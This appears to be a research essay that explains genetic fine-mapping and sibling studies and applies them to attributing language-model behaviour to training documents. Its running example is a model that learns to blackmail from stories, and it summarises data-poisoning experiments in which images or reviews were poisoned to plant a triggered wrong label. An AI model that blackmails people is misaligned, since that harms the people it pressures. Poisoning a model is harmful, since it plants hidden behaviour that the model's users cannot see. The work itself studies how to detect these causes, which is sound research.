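When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two copies of each chromosome swap long stretches of DNA. The breaks rarely fall between two nearby positions, so a child usually inherits neighboring alleles as a block. This causes linkage disequilibrium, which geneticists usually measure with the correlation *r* between two variants' allele counts. In *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) examined the genotypes of 574 people and found that the median variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. The mean was 26, because some variants correlate strongly with hundreds of others.

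*Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* (Wang and Huang, 2022) explains that one causal variant can therefore produce associations at hundreds or thousands of others. Genotyping arrays depend on this, since they measure common variants that serve as markers for unmeasured neighbors. A GWAS is good at finding regions of the genome that matter, but when experimenters alter the significant variants directly, most have no detectable effect.

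Two variants are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *r* = 0.9. A raises the trait by 1 unit and B has no effect. A regression on B alone will give an average slope of

β = *r* × 1 = 0.9,

and a larger sample will only make this wrong answer more precise. A regression on both variants gives the right slopes on average, 1 and 0. But the variance of each estimate is larger than it would be if A and B were uncorrelated, by a factor of

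1 / (1 − *r*²) = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

The study needs about 5.3 times as many people for the same precision, because only people whose counts of A and B differ help separate their effects. At *r* = 0.99 the factor is about 50, and at *r* = 1 no sample is large enough.

The strongest association may not be the causal one. Suppose A's effect is just large enough to reach the GWAS threshold on average, meaning that its *z*-score (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) averages 5.45. B's will average 4.9. B will then score higher than A by chance in about 11% of samples, or 35% if *r* is 0.99. With dozens of neighbors instead of one, some neighbor will quite likely score higher than the cause.

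### Conditional analysis

The simplest remedy is conditional analysis. A researcher adds the most strongly associated variant to the regression as a control variable and tests the others again. If another variant is still significant, they add that one too, and continue until no significant variants remain.

This works if the variant chosen at each step is a cause, but a variant that correlates with two causes can have a stronger association than either. In a simulation by Wang and Huang, a variant with no effect had an estimated slope of 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the two causal variants near it. Conditional analysis would choose that variant first and then adjust all the others for it. In a second simulation, two correlated variants had strong effects in opposite directions and largely masked each other's effects, so neither passed the significance threshold and the procedure would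 not have started.

### SuSiE and credible sets

The method of Wang and colleagues, called SuSiE (for "sum of single effects"), keeps track of the uncertainty at each step instead of committing to one variant. It starts from a regression on all the variants in a region,

*y* = *Xb* + *e*, with *b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*_L,

where *X* has one column per variant and *b* is the list of their effects. Each component *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on is a list with exactly one nonzero entry. Before looking at the data, the model usually treats every variant as equally likely to hold that entry, and assumes that the size of the effect follows a normal distribution around zero.

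With only one component, the calculation is short. For each variant *j*, the researcher computes a Bayes factor BF_*j*, which measures how much more probable the data are if *j* has an effect than if no variant does. The probability that *j* is the variant with the effect is then

α_*j* = BF_*j* / (BF₁ + BF₂ + … + BF_*p*),

where *p* is the number of variants. This is the variant's posterior inclusion probability, or PIP. To form a 95% credible set, the researcher lists the variants from the highest PIP to the lowest and keeps adding them until the total reaches 95%.

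Variants A and B from the earlier example have *z*-scores of 5.45 and 4.9. If the model allows for a wide range of effect sizes, A's Bayes factor is about 17 times B's, so the PIPs are 0.94 and 0.06. That is strong evidence for A, but the 95% credible set still contains both variants.

With several components, the algorithm estimates them in turn. For each one, it subtracts the current estimates of all the other effects from the trait and fits the one-effect model to what is left. It repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. The overall PIP of variant *j* is the probability that it is the variant behind at least one component, or 1 − (1 − α₁*ⱼ*)(1 − α₂*ⱼ*)…(1 − α_L*ⱼ*).

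Repeating the cycle lets SuSiE correct early mistakes. In one simulation with 1,000 variants, the variant with the strongest association had no effect. After one pass, the credible set contained that variant and neither of the two real causes. After ten passes, SuSiE produced two credible sets, of 3 and 37 variants, that each contained a real cause and left out the misleading variant.

A credible set has a 95% probability of containing *at least one* variant with an effect. Suppose variants 1 and 2 are identical in every person, as are variants 3 and 4, and one variant in each pair affects the trait. SuSiE will report the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A list of posterior inclusion probabilities would give 0.5 for all four variants and would not show which are alternatives to each other. The lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, would pick one combination without indicating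 that others fit equally well.

In simulations with a single cause, 98% of the reported sets contained it, and the median set had three variants. With five causes, 90% of the sets contained a cause, but SuSiE found only 37% of the causes. It is therefore much safer to draw conclusions from a variant's presence in a set than from its absence. In real data, the sets vary widely in size. A study of gene splicing in 87 people yielded 2,652 sets, of which 457 contained just one variant, while *Psoriasis risk allele function in activated Th1/17 cells* describes psoriasis sets with dozens of highly correlated variants.

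The probabilities also depend on several assumptions. Effects must be additive, and only a few variants in the region can have sizable effects. The cause must be among the measured variants; otherwise the set will list its closest substitutes and give them high probabilities. No confounding can remain. The correlations between variants must also be right, but many researchers have access only to published summary statistics and take the correlations from a different sample. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* that a single variant with its two allele labels swapped can make the results inaccurate.

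### What occurs together in a corpus

There seems to be no published account of what linkage disequilibrium corresponds to in a training corpus, so what follows is an argument by analogy. The relevant correlation is between the presence of one document and that of another across training runs. If two documents are in every run, their presence doesn't vary and so can't be correlated, and we can't learn anything about either by comparing the runs.

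Near-duplic documents are most like neighboring genetic variants. A story and its reprint contain almost the same words, so a quality filter will usually keep both or drop both. Documents on the same topic are also correlated, but more loosely. For example, the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed fiction, news and research about AI together.

The hardest case is a fixed mixture. If a developer always uses three tokens of forum text for every token of fiction, a run with more of one always has more of the other, and no number of such runs can separate their effects. Geneticists can sometimes address this problem by comparing populations, because two variants that always occur together in one population may occur separately in another. Comparing corpora from different developers might help in the same way, but the developers' models also differ in all the ways that make comparisons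 between model families unreliable.

The analogy is weaker in two respects. Linkage disequilibrium mostly fades with distance along the chromosome, so a geneticist knows where to look for variants correlated with a given one, but copies of a story can be anywhere in a corpus. More importantly, a variant that is merely correlated with a causal one usually has no effect, while a near-duplicate of an influential document would probably have had much the same influence by itself. Asking which of the two documents is the real cause is then a mistake, because either could be.

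### Why removing one document can mislead

Leave-one-out retraining can miss the effect of a story that is in the corpus twice. Suppose a model learns to blackmail if it trains on either copy. If we remove one copy and retrain, the model still blackmails, so each copy seems to have no effect.

Now suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each copy goes into a run. Adding the first copy changes *y* from 0 to 1 if the second is absent, which happens half the time, and otherwise changes nothing. Its average effect is 0.5, and so is the second copy's.

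This average can hide a different case, in which the model needs *both* documents to learn the behavior. Adding one then matters only when the other is present, which again happens half the time.

| What the model needs | Effect of removing one document from the full corpus | Average effect with coin-flip inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Either document | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both documents | 1 | 0.5 |

So the average effects are not enough to tell substitutes from documents that work only in combination. A researcher has to compare all four conditions: neither document, each one alone, and both.

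The probability of including each document also affects how easily its effect can be detected. If any one of *k* copies is enough to produce a behavior and each enters a training run with probability *p*, a given copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent, so its average effect is (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1). For ten copies, this is 0.002 when *p* is 0.5, but 0.39 when *p* is 0.1. Detecting the effects of more redundant documents therefore requires training on smaller subsets.

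*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports this sort of redundancy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. The researchers poisoned 50 of the images so that the model would give a chosen wrong label to pictures with a particular mark. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the wrong prediction. Individual poisoned images began to affect the prediction only in smaller training subsets, roughly 10% to 50% of the data.

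### Breaking the correlation with random subsets

If a researcher flips a separate coin to decide whether each document goes into each run, the documents occur independently, which removes the linkage disequilibrium before the researcher collects any outcomes. A and B are then uncorrelated apart from chance, a regression on B alone gives a slope of zero on average, and including both documents in the regression no longer inflates the variance.

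Two papers from 2022 turned this idea into general methods for data attribution. (Feldman and Zhang had already compared average outcomes with and without each example across random subsets in 2020.) Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a fixed size and then fitted a linear equation that predicts a classifier's output from the list of images in its subset:

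*g*(*S*) = θ₀ + Σ θ*ⱼ* · 1[*j* is in *S*].

Here 1[*j* is in *S*] equals 1 if subset *S* includes training image *j* and 0 otherwise. The output is the model's margin on one test image, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The team chose the weights θ to minimize

(average squared prediction error) + λ Σ |θ*ⱼ*|.

The second term, the lasso penalty, pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on only a few of the training images. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 models with the best penalty.

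Each of those 300,000 models was trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Training one took 17 seconds on an A100, an AI chip older than the H100, so training them all took about 1,400 chip-hours. The team trained about four million models in total, including those for other subset sizes and for a second dataset, of satellite images.

The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of models trained on new random subsets. That figure pools many test images, some much easier than others, so it partly reflects differences between images. In a more demanding test, the team removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the margin. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. For about half of the 300 test images examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to cause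 a misclassification. For a fifth, removing 40 was enough, whereas the best rival method needed to remove more than 600.

These results are strong evidence that the weights reflect causes, at least in small image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues list it as an open question why a simple sum predicts neural network training so well. As expected, redundancy made some influential images harder to detect. For one test image, the fit to 50% subsets missed a group of near-duplicates that the fit to 10% subsets found.

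### Average marginal effects

Lin and colleagues deal with the choice of subset size by averaging over it. For each run they first draw an inclusion probability *p* from a range of values, and then include each document with that probability. The average marginal effect of document *n* is

AME*ₙ* = E[*U*(*S* + *n*) − *U*(*S*)],

where *S* is a random subset without *n* and *U* is the measured behavior of a model trained on it. If *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this equals the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. With ten copies of which any one is enough, each then gets a tenth of the credit.

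But varying *p* introduces a confounder. Runs with a high *p* contain more of every document, so the presence of one document again correlates with the presence of others, much as alleles correlate in a sample that mixes two populations. The team corrects for this in the regression by giving document *n* the value 1/(√*v* · *p*) in runs that include it and −1/(√*v* · (1 − *p*)) in runs that don't. Here *v* is the average of 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. This value for document *n* averages zero at every *p*, so the correlation disappears, and with unlimited data the regression slope is exactly AME*ₙ*/√*v*.

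A lasso then estimates all the slopes together. If only *k* of the *N* documents have an effect, the number of models required grows in proportion to *k* log *N*, so it can be far smaller than *N*. The team tested this by poisoning training data and using the method to look for the poisoned items. In the table, precision is the share of selected items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method found.

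| Training data | Items to choose from | Poisoned items | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50,000 images | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50,000 images | 50 | about 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5,025 web sources | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 user sources | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

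Poisoning suits the method because the attacker knows that only a few items cause the behavior. Lin and colleagues also expect sparsity to hold for unusual predictions that depend on a handful of examples. A general tendency such as blackmail could be more like height, which has many causes with tiny effects. If 100,000 of the roughly 700 million documents in a corpus like that of Tice and colleagues contributed, *k* log₂ *N* would be about 3 million training runs, before multiplying by the constants of 8 to 48 that Lin and colleagues used in their experiments.

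### Making random subsets affordable

One way to reduce the compute needed is to train each model less. For the fine-tuned rows in the table, the team started from a model trained on the full dataset and continued training it on each subset. This is much faster, but every model has already learned from the documents that its subset leaves out. The estimates therefore describe the effect of further training on a document, which may differ from the effect of never having included it.

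Newer methods avoid most of the retraining. *TRAK* (2023) approximates datamodels with gradients from a small number of trained models. In *Daunce*, Pan, Ye and colleagues fine-tune a set of slightly perturbed models and score each training example by how its loss varies with the test example's loss across those models. They have applied this method to OpenAI's GPT models. But a story and its reprint have nearly the same loss in every model, so their scores will be nearly equal whether the model learned from one or both. The main advantage of random subsets is that they separate documents that normally occur together, and a method that doesn't vary which documents are in the training data loses that advantage.

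Grouping documents keeps that advantage. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups by date, then randomly selected groups and, within those, users. With 1,500 models, this two-stage method found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false positives, while the one-stage version had not yet found any.

For a behavior with many small causes, a developer could measure the effects of groups of documents instead of single documents. Suppose the developer sorts a corpus into 20 groups, such as AI fiction, AI research and forum posts, and trains 32 models. In a balanced design, each group is in half of the runs and each pair of groups is in a quarter of them, so every run provides information about every group. By the rule given earlier, this is enough to detect an effect of one standard deviation for each of the 20 groups, using the same 640,000 H100 hours that would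 otherwise test one document. The main drawback is that such a small design can't separate a group's own effect from some of the interactions between other groups. Related documents also have to be grouped together. If reprints of the AI stories end up among the forum posts, removing the fiction group would leave copies of the stories in the corpus.

### Credible sets instead of ranked lists

Attribution methods usually produce a ranked list of documents. If the top two are a story and its reprint, their order may be only noise. Someone who deletes the first and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the method failed. A credible set would instead include both, meaning that at least one document in the set very probably matters but the data aren't enough to tell which.

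No published work appears to have applied SuSiE or similar fine-mapping to training data. Ilyas and colleagues leave even confidence intervals for datamodel weights to future work. The lasso may also be unreliable for this purpose. *Dissection of a Complex Disease Susceptibility Region* reports that in fine-mapping simulations, a lasso tuned for the best predictions selected very many false causes. Ilyas and colleagues choose the penalty for their datamodels in a similar way, although their random subsets avoid the strong correlations that make genetic data difficult.

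Lin and colleagues adapted knockoffs, a tool from genetics that uses fake variables as a control group. For each document they generate a second set of coin flips that has no influence on training, and they select a document only if its coefficient is sufficiently larger than those of the fakes. This requires knowing how the real variables are distributed, which geneticists have to model but a developer who flipped the coins already knows. Knockoffs don't solve the problem of perfect correlation, however. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply in a discussion of gene hunting with knockoffs, acknowledges that the method has no power to choose between nearly identical variants and recommends testing them as a group.

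Credible sets would be most informative when there are few runs. With 20 runs, each including a given document with probability one half, there are only about a million possible patterns of inclusion. In a corpus of 700 million documents, each document would share its exact pattern with nearly 670 others. A credible set that included one of them would have to include them all, though most would be otherwise unrelated. SuSiE users normally discard sets whose members correlate weakly, but this set would pass that check because its members correlate perfectly. The set would be useless for finding the cause, but its size would make that obvious, whereas a ranked list could arbitrarily put one of the 670 at the top.

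Prior knowledge could shrink such a set. Geneticists often give a higher prior probability to variants that change a protein, and a developer could do the same for documents about AI. But if the question is whether stories about hostile AI cause a model to blackmail, a prior that favors those stories assumes part of the answer. Such a prior would be reasonable for choosing what to test next, but much less reasonable for reporting a conclusion.

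Credible sets also don't identify substitutes. With enough runs and independent coin flips, SuSiE would separate a story from its reprint and report two sets of one document each, because each has its own average effect of 0.5. It would not show that the developer must delete both to change the model. To find that out, the developer has to search the corpus for similar documents, remove the whole group and retrain.

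## What comparing siblings identifies in genetics

Fine-mapping only works if no confounding remains, and the research on height showed that adjusting for ancestry can't guarantee this. Comparing siblings is a stronger safeguard because they have the same parents and inherit alleles from them almost at random, which makes the comparison close to a randomized experiment.

### Subtracting one sibling from the other

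Suppose two siblings have trait values *y*₁ and *y*₂ and carry *x*₁ and *x*₂ copies of an allele. Then

*y*₁ = δ*x*₁ + *f* + *e*₁

*y*₂ = δ*x*₂ + *f* + *e*₂.

Here δ is the direct genetic effect, meaning the effect of a person's own allele on that person's own trait. It needs a different symbol from the GWAS slope β, which can include much else. The family term *f* is everything the siblings share that affects the trait, such as their parents' genes and income, their ancestry and the neighborhood they grew up in. Everything else is in *e*. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

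*y*₁ − *y*₂ = δ(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The family term cancels, however large it is, and nobody has to measure it or even know what it contains. With many pairs, a researcher can estimate δ by fitting a line to the differences:

δ̂ = Σ(*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*y*₁ − *y*₂) / Σ(*x*₁ − *x*₂)².

In the earlier example of populations A and B, an ordinary GWAS found an effect of 2.65 units per copy for an allele that does nothing. But siblings belong to the same population, so the 6-unit difference between populations is part of *f*, and the sibling estimate is zero on average.

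Even after *f* cancels, siblings differ in their birth order, friends and illnesses, all of which are in *e*, and the estimate would be biased if these correlated with the alleles. Comparing siblings who went to different schools has this weakness, because whatever led the family to choose different schools may also affect the outcome. Alleles don't have this problem, because chance determines which ones each child gets. If an allele influences whom someone befriends, that influence is part of its direct effect.

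### Trios and imputed parents

*Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices* points out that inheritance is random only for a given pair of parents. A child whose parents both have two copies of an allele is certain to inherit two copies, and such parents may also differ from others in wealth or ancestry.

A trio study therefore includes the parents in the equation. Researchers collect DNA from a child and both parents and fit

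*y* = δ*x* + α_m *x*_m + α_f *x*_f + *e*,

where *x*_m and *x*_f are the mother's and father's allele counts. Once the equation accounts for the parents, the only variation left in *x* is the coin flip. The coefficients α_m and α_f capture every other reason why the parents' alleles might predict the child's trait. An ordinary GWAS leaves the parents out. Each extra copy in a child goes with half an extra copy in each parent on average, so if people choose partners at random the GWAS slope is

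β = δ + α, with α = (α_m + α_f)/2.

One can also think of the allele that a parent did not pass on as the control group, because it was in the same parent and the same home as the allele the child received.

Complete trios, in which a person and both parents are genotyped, are scarce. Young, Nehzati and colleagues (2022), in *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*, found 39,619 people in the UK Biobank's largest ancestry group who had at least one parent or sibling in the data. Only 894 had both parents in the data, and most had only siblings. The researchers therefore inferred as much as they could about the missing parents' genotypes.

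At any position in the genome, two siblings have a one in four chance of having inherited the same alleles from both parents, a one in two chance of sharing an allele from just one parent, and a one in four chance of sharing neither. Their DNA reveals two, three or four of the parents' four alleles, respectively, or three on average. Researchers can tell these cases apart because siblings share DNA in long blocks. In 31 families where the parents' DNA was available as a check, researchers inferred the sharing correctly 99.65% of the time. They replace each unknown parental allele with the population average, so if 30% of people's alleles at that position are G, it counts as 0.3 of a G.

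It may seem odd that filling in data from the siblings can add information. Siblings who inherited the same alleles have *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0, so they contribute nothing to the sibling difference. But they do help estimate δ + α, as in an ordinary GWAS. Other pairs reveal enough about their parents to estimate α separately, and subtracting it gives a second estimate of δ. If *r* is the correlation between siblings in whatever the regression leaves unexplained, the method multiplies the effective sample size by

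1 + (1 − *r*) / [3(1 + *r*)],

which is 1.33 when *r* is zero and 1.18 when it is 0.3.

*Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness* (Guan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to people with no relatives in the data, who also help estimate δ + α. In the UK Biobank, this increased the sample from the 35,259 people with a sibling to 408,254. For 19 traits, the effective sample size was 47% to 107% larger than with sibling differences.

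This precision depends on assuming that one allele frequency fits everyone. In a simulation of two populations about as different as Europeans and East Asians, the method produced false effects, while sibling differences did not. With differences typical of neighboring European populations, the bias was too small to detect. For more varied samples, Guan and colleagues offer another estimator that never uses population frequencies, but it gained only 10% to 21% over sibling differences.

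### Assortative mating and parental effects

Comparing siblings removes confounding from assortative mating as well as from stratification. Assortative mating is the tendency of people to have children with partners who resemble them, and adjustment for ancestry can easily miss its effects. If tall people tend to choose tall partners, a child who gets a height-increasing allele from one parent is more likely to get different height-increasing alleles from the other. Alleles on separate chromosomes then become correlated, and the GWAS estimate for each one includes part of the others' effects. Within a family, chromosomes pass to children independently, so a sibling who gets one such allele is no more likely to get those on other chromosomes.

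When this has gone on for many generations, theory predicts that

β = δ / (1 − *r*_δ),

where *r*_δ is the correlation between the two parents' total direct genetic effects on the trait. A correlation of 0.2 would make every GWAS slope 25% too large. The ranking of the variants would stay the same, whereas stratification exaggerates some effects and hides others.

The comparison also removes indirect genetic effects, in which one person's genes affect another person. For example, alleles that lead parents to stay in school longer might also lead them to read to their children more. Researchers can look for such effects by testing whether the alleles that parents didn't pass on predict the child's schooling. Those alleles cannot act in the child's body, so any association must arise some other way.

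Kong and colleagues did this in Iceland in 2018, using a polygenic score for education. Young and colleagues report that the direct effect was 0.70 times the score's association with educational attainment. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so the direct effect alone accounted for 49% of the variance the score explained. In the UK Biobank the ratio was 0.50, so the direct effect accounted for 25%. *Estimating indirect parental genetic effects on offspring phenotypes using virtual parental genotypes* found, in 19,066 British sibling pairs, that the parents' imputed scores strongly predicted education after correcting for the children's own alleles.

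The remainder can't be attributed to parenting alone. Untransmitted alleles also differ between populations and are subject to assortative mating, so their associations reflect both kinds of confounding, as Veller and Coop (2024) explain in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*. Young and colleagues found signs of this confounding. Even after they adjusted for 40 principal components, their estimates of α correlated with birthplace within Britain, roughly along a line from south-east to north-west, and more strongly than their estimates of direct effects did. The confounding makes α harder to interpret but does not affect the estimate of δ, which requires only that the regression account for the parents' genotypes.

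### How much the associations shrink

*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, by Howe and colleagues, was the largest study of siblings when it appeared in 2022. It combined data on 178,076 people from 77,832 groups of siblings in 19 cohorts. For each of 25 traits, the team estimated the effects of variants twice in the same people, once by ordinary GWAS and once by comparing each person with the average of their siblings. They chose the variants using data from other people in the UK Biobank, so that chance overestimates in the sibling data wouldn't exaggerate the difference between the two estimates.

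Associations with height were 10% smaller within families (95% interval 8% to 12%), and those with educational attainment were 47% smaller (41% to 52%). Cognitive ability and smoking fell in between, at about 20%. Associations with body mass index, blood pressure and most of the molecular traits, such as cholesterol, changed little. The associations shrank most for traits with a large social component, plausibly because these traits vary more with family background and geography.

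In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) analyzed 34 traits in 17 cohorts using the imputation method and disputed part of this account. One of their criticisms is that when researchers fill in unmeasured variants statistically, as they often do, the guesses are sometimes inconsistent with the family relationships between siblings' genotypes. Howe and colleagues kept variants with a quality score above 0.3, while Tan and colleagues required at least 0.99.

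Their other criticism is that Howe and colleagues looked only at variants with strong GWAS associations. Suppose two variants each have a direct effect of 1, and confounding adds 0.5 to one GWAS slope and subtracts 0.5 from the other. The slopes are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to the correct value. But researchers who select only slopes above 1 will keep just the first variant and find that its estimated effect is a third smaller within families. Using a separate sample to choose the variants doesn't prevent this if that sample has the same confounding.

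Across the genome, Tan and colleagues found that GWAS effects were too large on average for height and systolic blood pressure, and too small for ten other traits, including cognitive performance. For educational attainment, the estimated inflation was 13%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the correlation between direct and GWAS effects on education was only 0.69, and 27 of the 30 traits with enough data had correlations below 1. Factors unrelated to the direct effects accounted for about 11% of the variance in GWAS effects for height, 48% for education and 59% for depressive symptoms. The team thinks uncorrected stratification is the main cause.

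The two studies also differ on heritability, which here means the share of the differences between people that common variants account for. Howe and colleagues reported that the heritability of cognitive ability fell from 24% in the ordinary estimate to 14% within families, but Tan and colleagues found about 19% for both. Both studies found a large drop for education, from 13% or 14% to 4% in Howe and 7% in Tan. I therefore trust the conclusion that ordinary GWAS estimates for education are badly confounded, but not the claim that they are about twice as large as they should be.

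Trios give similar results for height. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian study with DNA from 44,017 complete trios. Accounting for the parents reduced the associations between known height variants and children's height by 11%, and the associations between known education variants and school test results at age 10 by 23%. The 23% isn't directly comparable with the 47% above, which concerned adults' educational attainment.

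### What the subtraction leaves in

Siblings can affect each other, and those effects don't cancel. If each extra copy in one sibling changes the other's trait by η, the equations become

*y*₁ = δ*x*₁ + η*x*₂ + *f* + *e*₁

*y*₂ = δ*x*₂ + η*x*₁ + *f* + *e*₂,

and their difference has a slope of δ − η. If δ is 1 and η is 0.2, perhaps because a younger child imitates a studious older one, the estimate is 0.8. If siblings instead try to be different from each other, η is negative and the estimate is too large. Trio studies avoid this bias, because one sibling's coin flips are independent of the other's given the parents. Imputed parents also make it possible to estimate δ and η separately. Young and colleagues did so with the education score and found no significant sibling effect on any of nine traits, so the bias is probably small, at least for those.

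Linkage disequilibrium is a more general limitation, because a sibling who has an extra copy of one allele usually has its neighbors too. In the formula of Veller and Coop, a variant that is correlated with the tested one affects the estimate in proportion to

1 − 2*c*,

where *c* is the probability that the two are separated when a parent makes an egg or sperm cell. Variants on different chromosomes have *c* = 0.5 and drop out. For a variant with *c* = 0.001, the factor is 0.998, so almost its full contribution remains. A sibling study can show that a stretch of DNA matters, but identifying the causal variant within it still takes fine-mapping.

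Selective recruitment can also make alleles correlate with environment in a study's sample. Suppose that only well-educated people volunteer. Volunteers with few education-increasing alleles will tend to have had other advantages, so alleles and environment will be negatively correlated among volunteers even though they weren't at conception. Young and colleagues suspect that this explains some of their stranger results, such as the correlation of −0.59 between δ and α for cognitive ability in the UK Biobank. In a simulation where the true correlation was zero, strongly selective recruitment produced a correlation of −0.26.

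### Only some parents flip a coin

Veller, Przeworski and Coop (2024), in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects*, raise a problem that remains even in a perfect trio study. A parent with two different alleles at a position is heterozygous and may pass on either. A parent with two identical alleles is homozygous and can pass on only that one. Nothing is random in the second case. Geneticists had long known that this costs statistical power, and *A three-stage approach for genome-wide association studies with family data* notes that families with two homozygous parents add none. Veller and colleagues show that it also changes what the study estimates, if an allele's effect varies from family to family. The result is

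average effect in the population + average deviation from it in families with a heterozygous parent.

Suppose an allele raises a trait by 2 units in one environment and has no effect in another, with half the population in each, so that the average effect is 1. If its frequency is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, the proportions of heterozygous parents are 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The family estimate weights the two environments accordingly:

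(0.50 × 2 + 0.18 × 0) / (0.50 + 0.18) ≈ 1.47.

The estimate is unconfounded and is a correct average for the children of heterozygous parents, which economists would call a local average treatment effect, but it is 47% too high for the population. A large difference in allele frequency doesn't always cause this error. With frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, the proportion of heterozygous parents is 0.32 in both environments, so the estimate is exactly 1.

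Polygenic scores are harder to interpret, because different parents are heterozygous at different variants. If a score has two variants, and one family's parents are heterozygous only at the first while another family's are heterozygous only at the second, the within-family slope mixes the first variant's effect in one family with the second variant's effect in the other. The slope need not be the average effect of the score in any group of families. It would be if each family's environment multiplied all the genetic effects by one common factor and the score's weights were proportional to the true effects, but Veller and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely. The weights usually come from an ordinary GWAS, and Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* that taking differences between siblings does not remove indirect effects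 from the weights.

This makes ratios such as the 0.70 from Iceland less certain. They compare a within-family slope with a population-wide one, and treating the ratio as the direct share assumes that direct effects are the same in both. If people choose partners at random, only half of a score's variance lies within families. The within-family slope measures what that half contributes to differences in the trait, so applying it to the other half is an extrapolation.

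This bias arises only if the allele's effect varies between environments and heterozygous parents are more common in some of those environments than in others. Its size depends on both differences. Variation in effects is well established in plants and animals, where researchers can control both genes and surroundings, but Veller and colleagues acknowledge that the human evidence is limited. In the samples geneticists mostly use, heterozygous parents are only slightly more common in some environments than in others. If the allele frequencies in the example were 0.32 and 0.30, the estimate would be 1.02 instead of 1.47, even though the allele has an effect in only one of the two environments.

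Veller and colleagues expect these biases to be smaller than the confounding in an ordinary GWAS, and still recommend family studies. A nonzero family estimate remains good evidence that some DNA at or near the variant has a direct effect in at least some people. The size of the effect is less certain in samples of mixed ancestry, where stratification is worst and so researchers most need family designs.

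### The cost in precision

About half of the variation in allele counts lies within families, so standard errors should grow by about 41% (a factor of √2). Corfield and colleagues observed an increase of 38%. Their ordinary GWAS found 98 significant variants for height and 26 for school results, but after they accounted for the parents, only five remained significant for height and one for school results.

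The other 93 height variants were not necessarily false positives. A variant that just passes the GWAS threshold has a *z*-score of 5.45. If its effect shrinks by 11% and its standard error grows by 38%, its *z*-score falls to 3.5, well short of the threshold, even though most of the effect is direct. Tan and colleagues stress that their results don't cast doubt on strong associations that other studies have replicated, and that ordinary GWAS remains the best way to find variants.

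Family data are more valuable for conclusions based on the sum of many weak associations, like the one about selection for height. For example, in ordinary GWAS data, the genetic effects on education and body mass index have a correlation of −0.29, which might suggest that many of the same genes influence both. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 (standard error 0.045) between the direct effects, so there may be no such overlap.

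## Training runs that differ only in selected data

Sibling runs are training runs that share a recipe and differ only in data that the experimenter chose to change. A developer can create them, whereas geneticists have to find siblings to study. Subtracting one run's result from the other's cancels whatever the two runs have in common, just as comparing siblings cancels the family term. Sibling runs can also differ in a single document, a finer change than sibling studies allow, since those can't separate an allele's effect from the effects of neighboring alleles.

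### How to build a pair

Both runs usually start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. They load the same weights and the same optimizer state, which holds running averages based on recent gradients for each weight. The training algorithm uses these averages to decide how far to move each weight next. Both runs also follow the same learning-rate schedule and use the same seed, which fixes the data order.

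The researcher then changes the chosen documents in one of the runs. Deleting a document would move every later document forward, so later batches would contain different documents in the two runs. Researchers avoid this by replacing the document instead. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped documents between neighboring stretches of a model's training data. In more than 96% of the swaps, the new document had exactly as many tokens as the old one, so the surrounding documents did not move.

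All this requires the original data, their exact order and intermediate checkpoints with optimizer states. Few developers release these. Much of the work uses OLMo 2, a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has published all three.

### What pairing can save

Suppose that runs with different seeds give results with a standard deviation of σ, and that the two members of a pair, which share a seed, have results with a correlation of ρ. The variance of the difference between them is

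2σ²(1 − ρ).

If a random seed lowers the blackmail rate by 3 points in both runs, the difference between them doesn't change. Only random effects that differ between the runs add noise to this comparison.

Take an effect half as large as σ, and suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Without pairing, the normal approximation gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 runs in each arm,

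or 126 in total. With pairing, the number of pairs is the same figure multiplied by (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, about 7 pairs are enough, or 14 runs. (A *t*-test, which allows for having to estimate the spread from so few pairs, needs about 9.) If ρ is 0.5, the researcher needs 32 pairs, and if ρ is zero, 63 pairs, which saves nothing.

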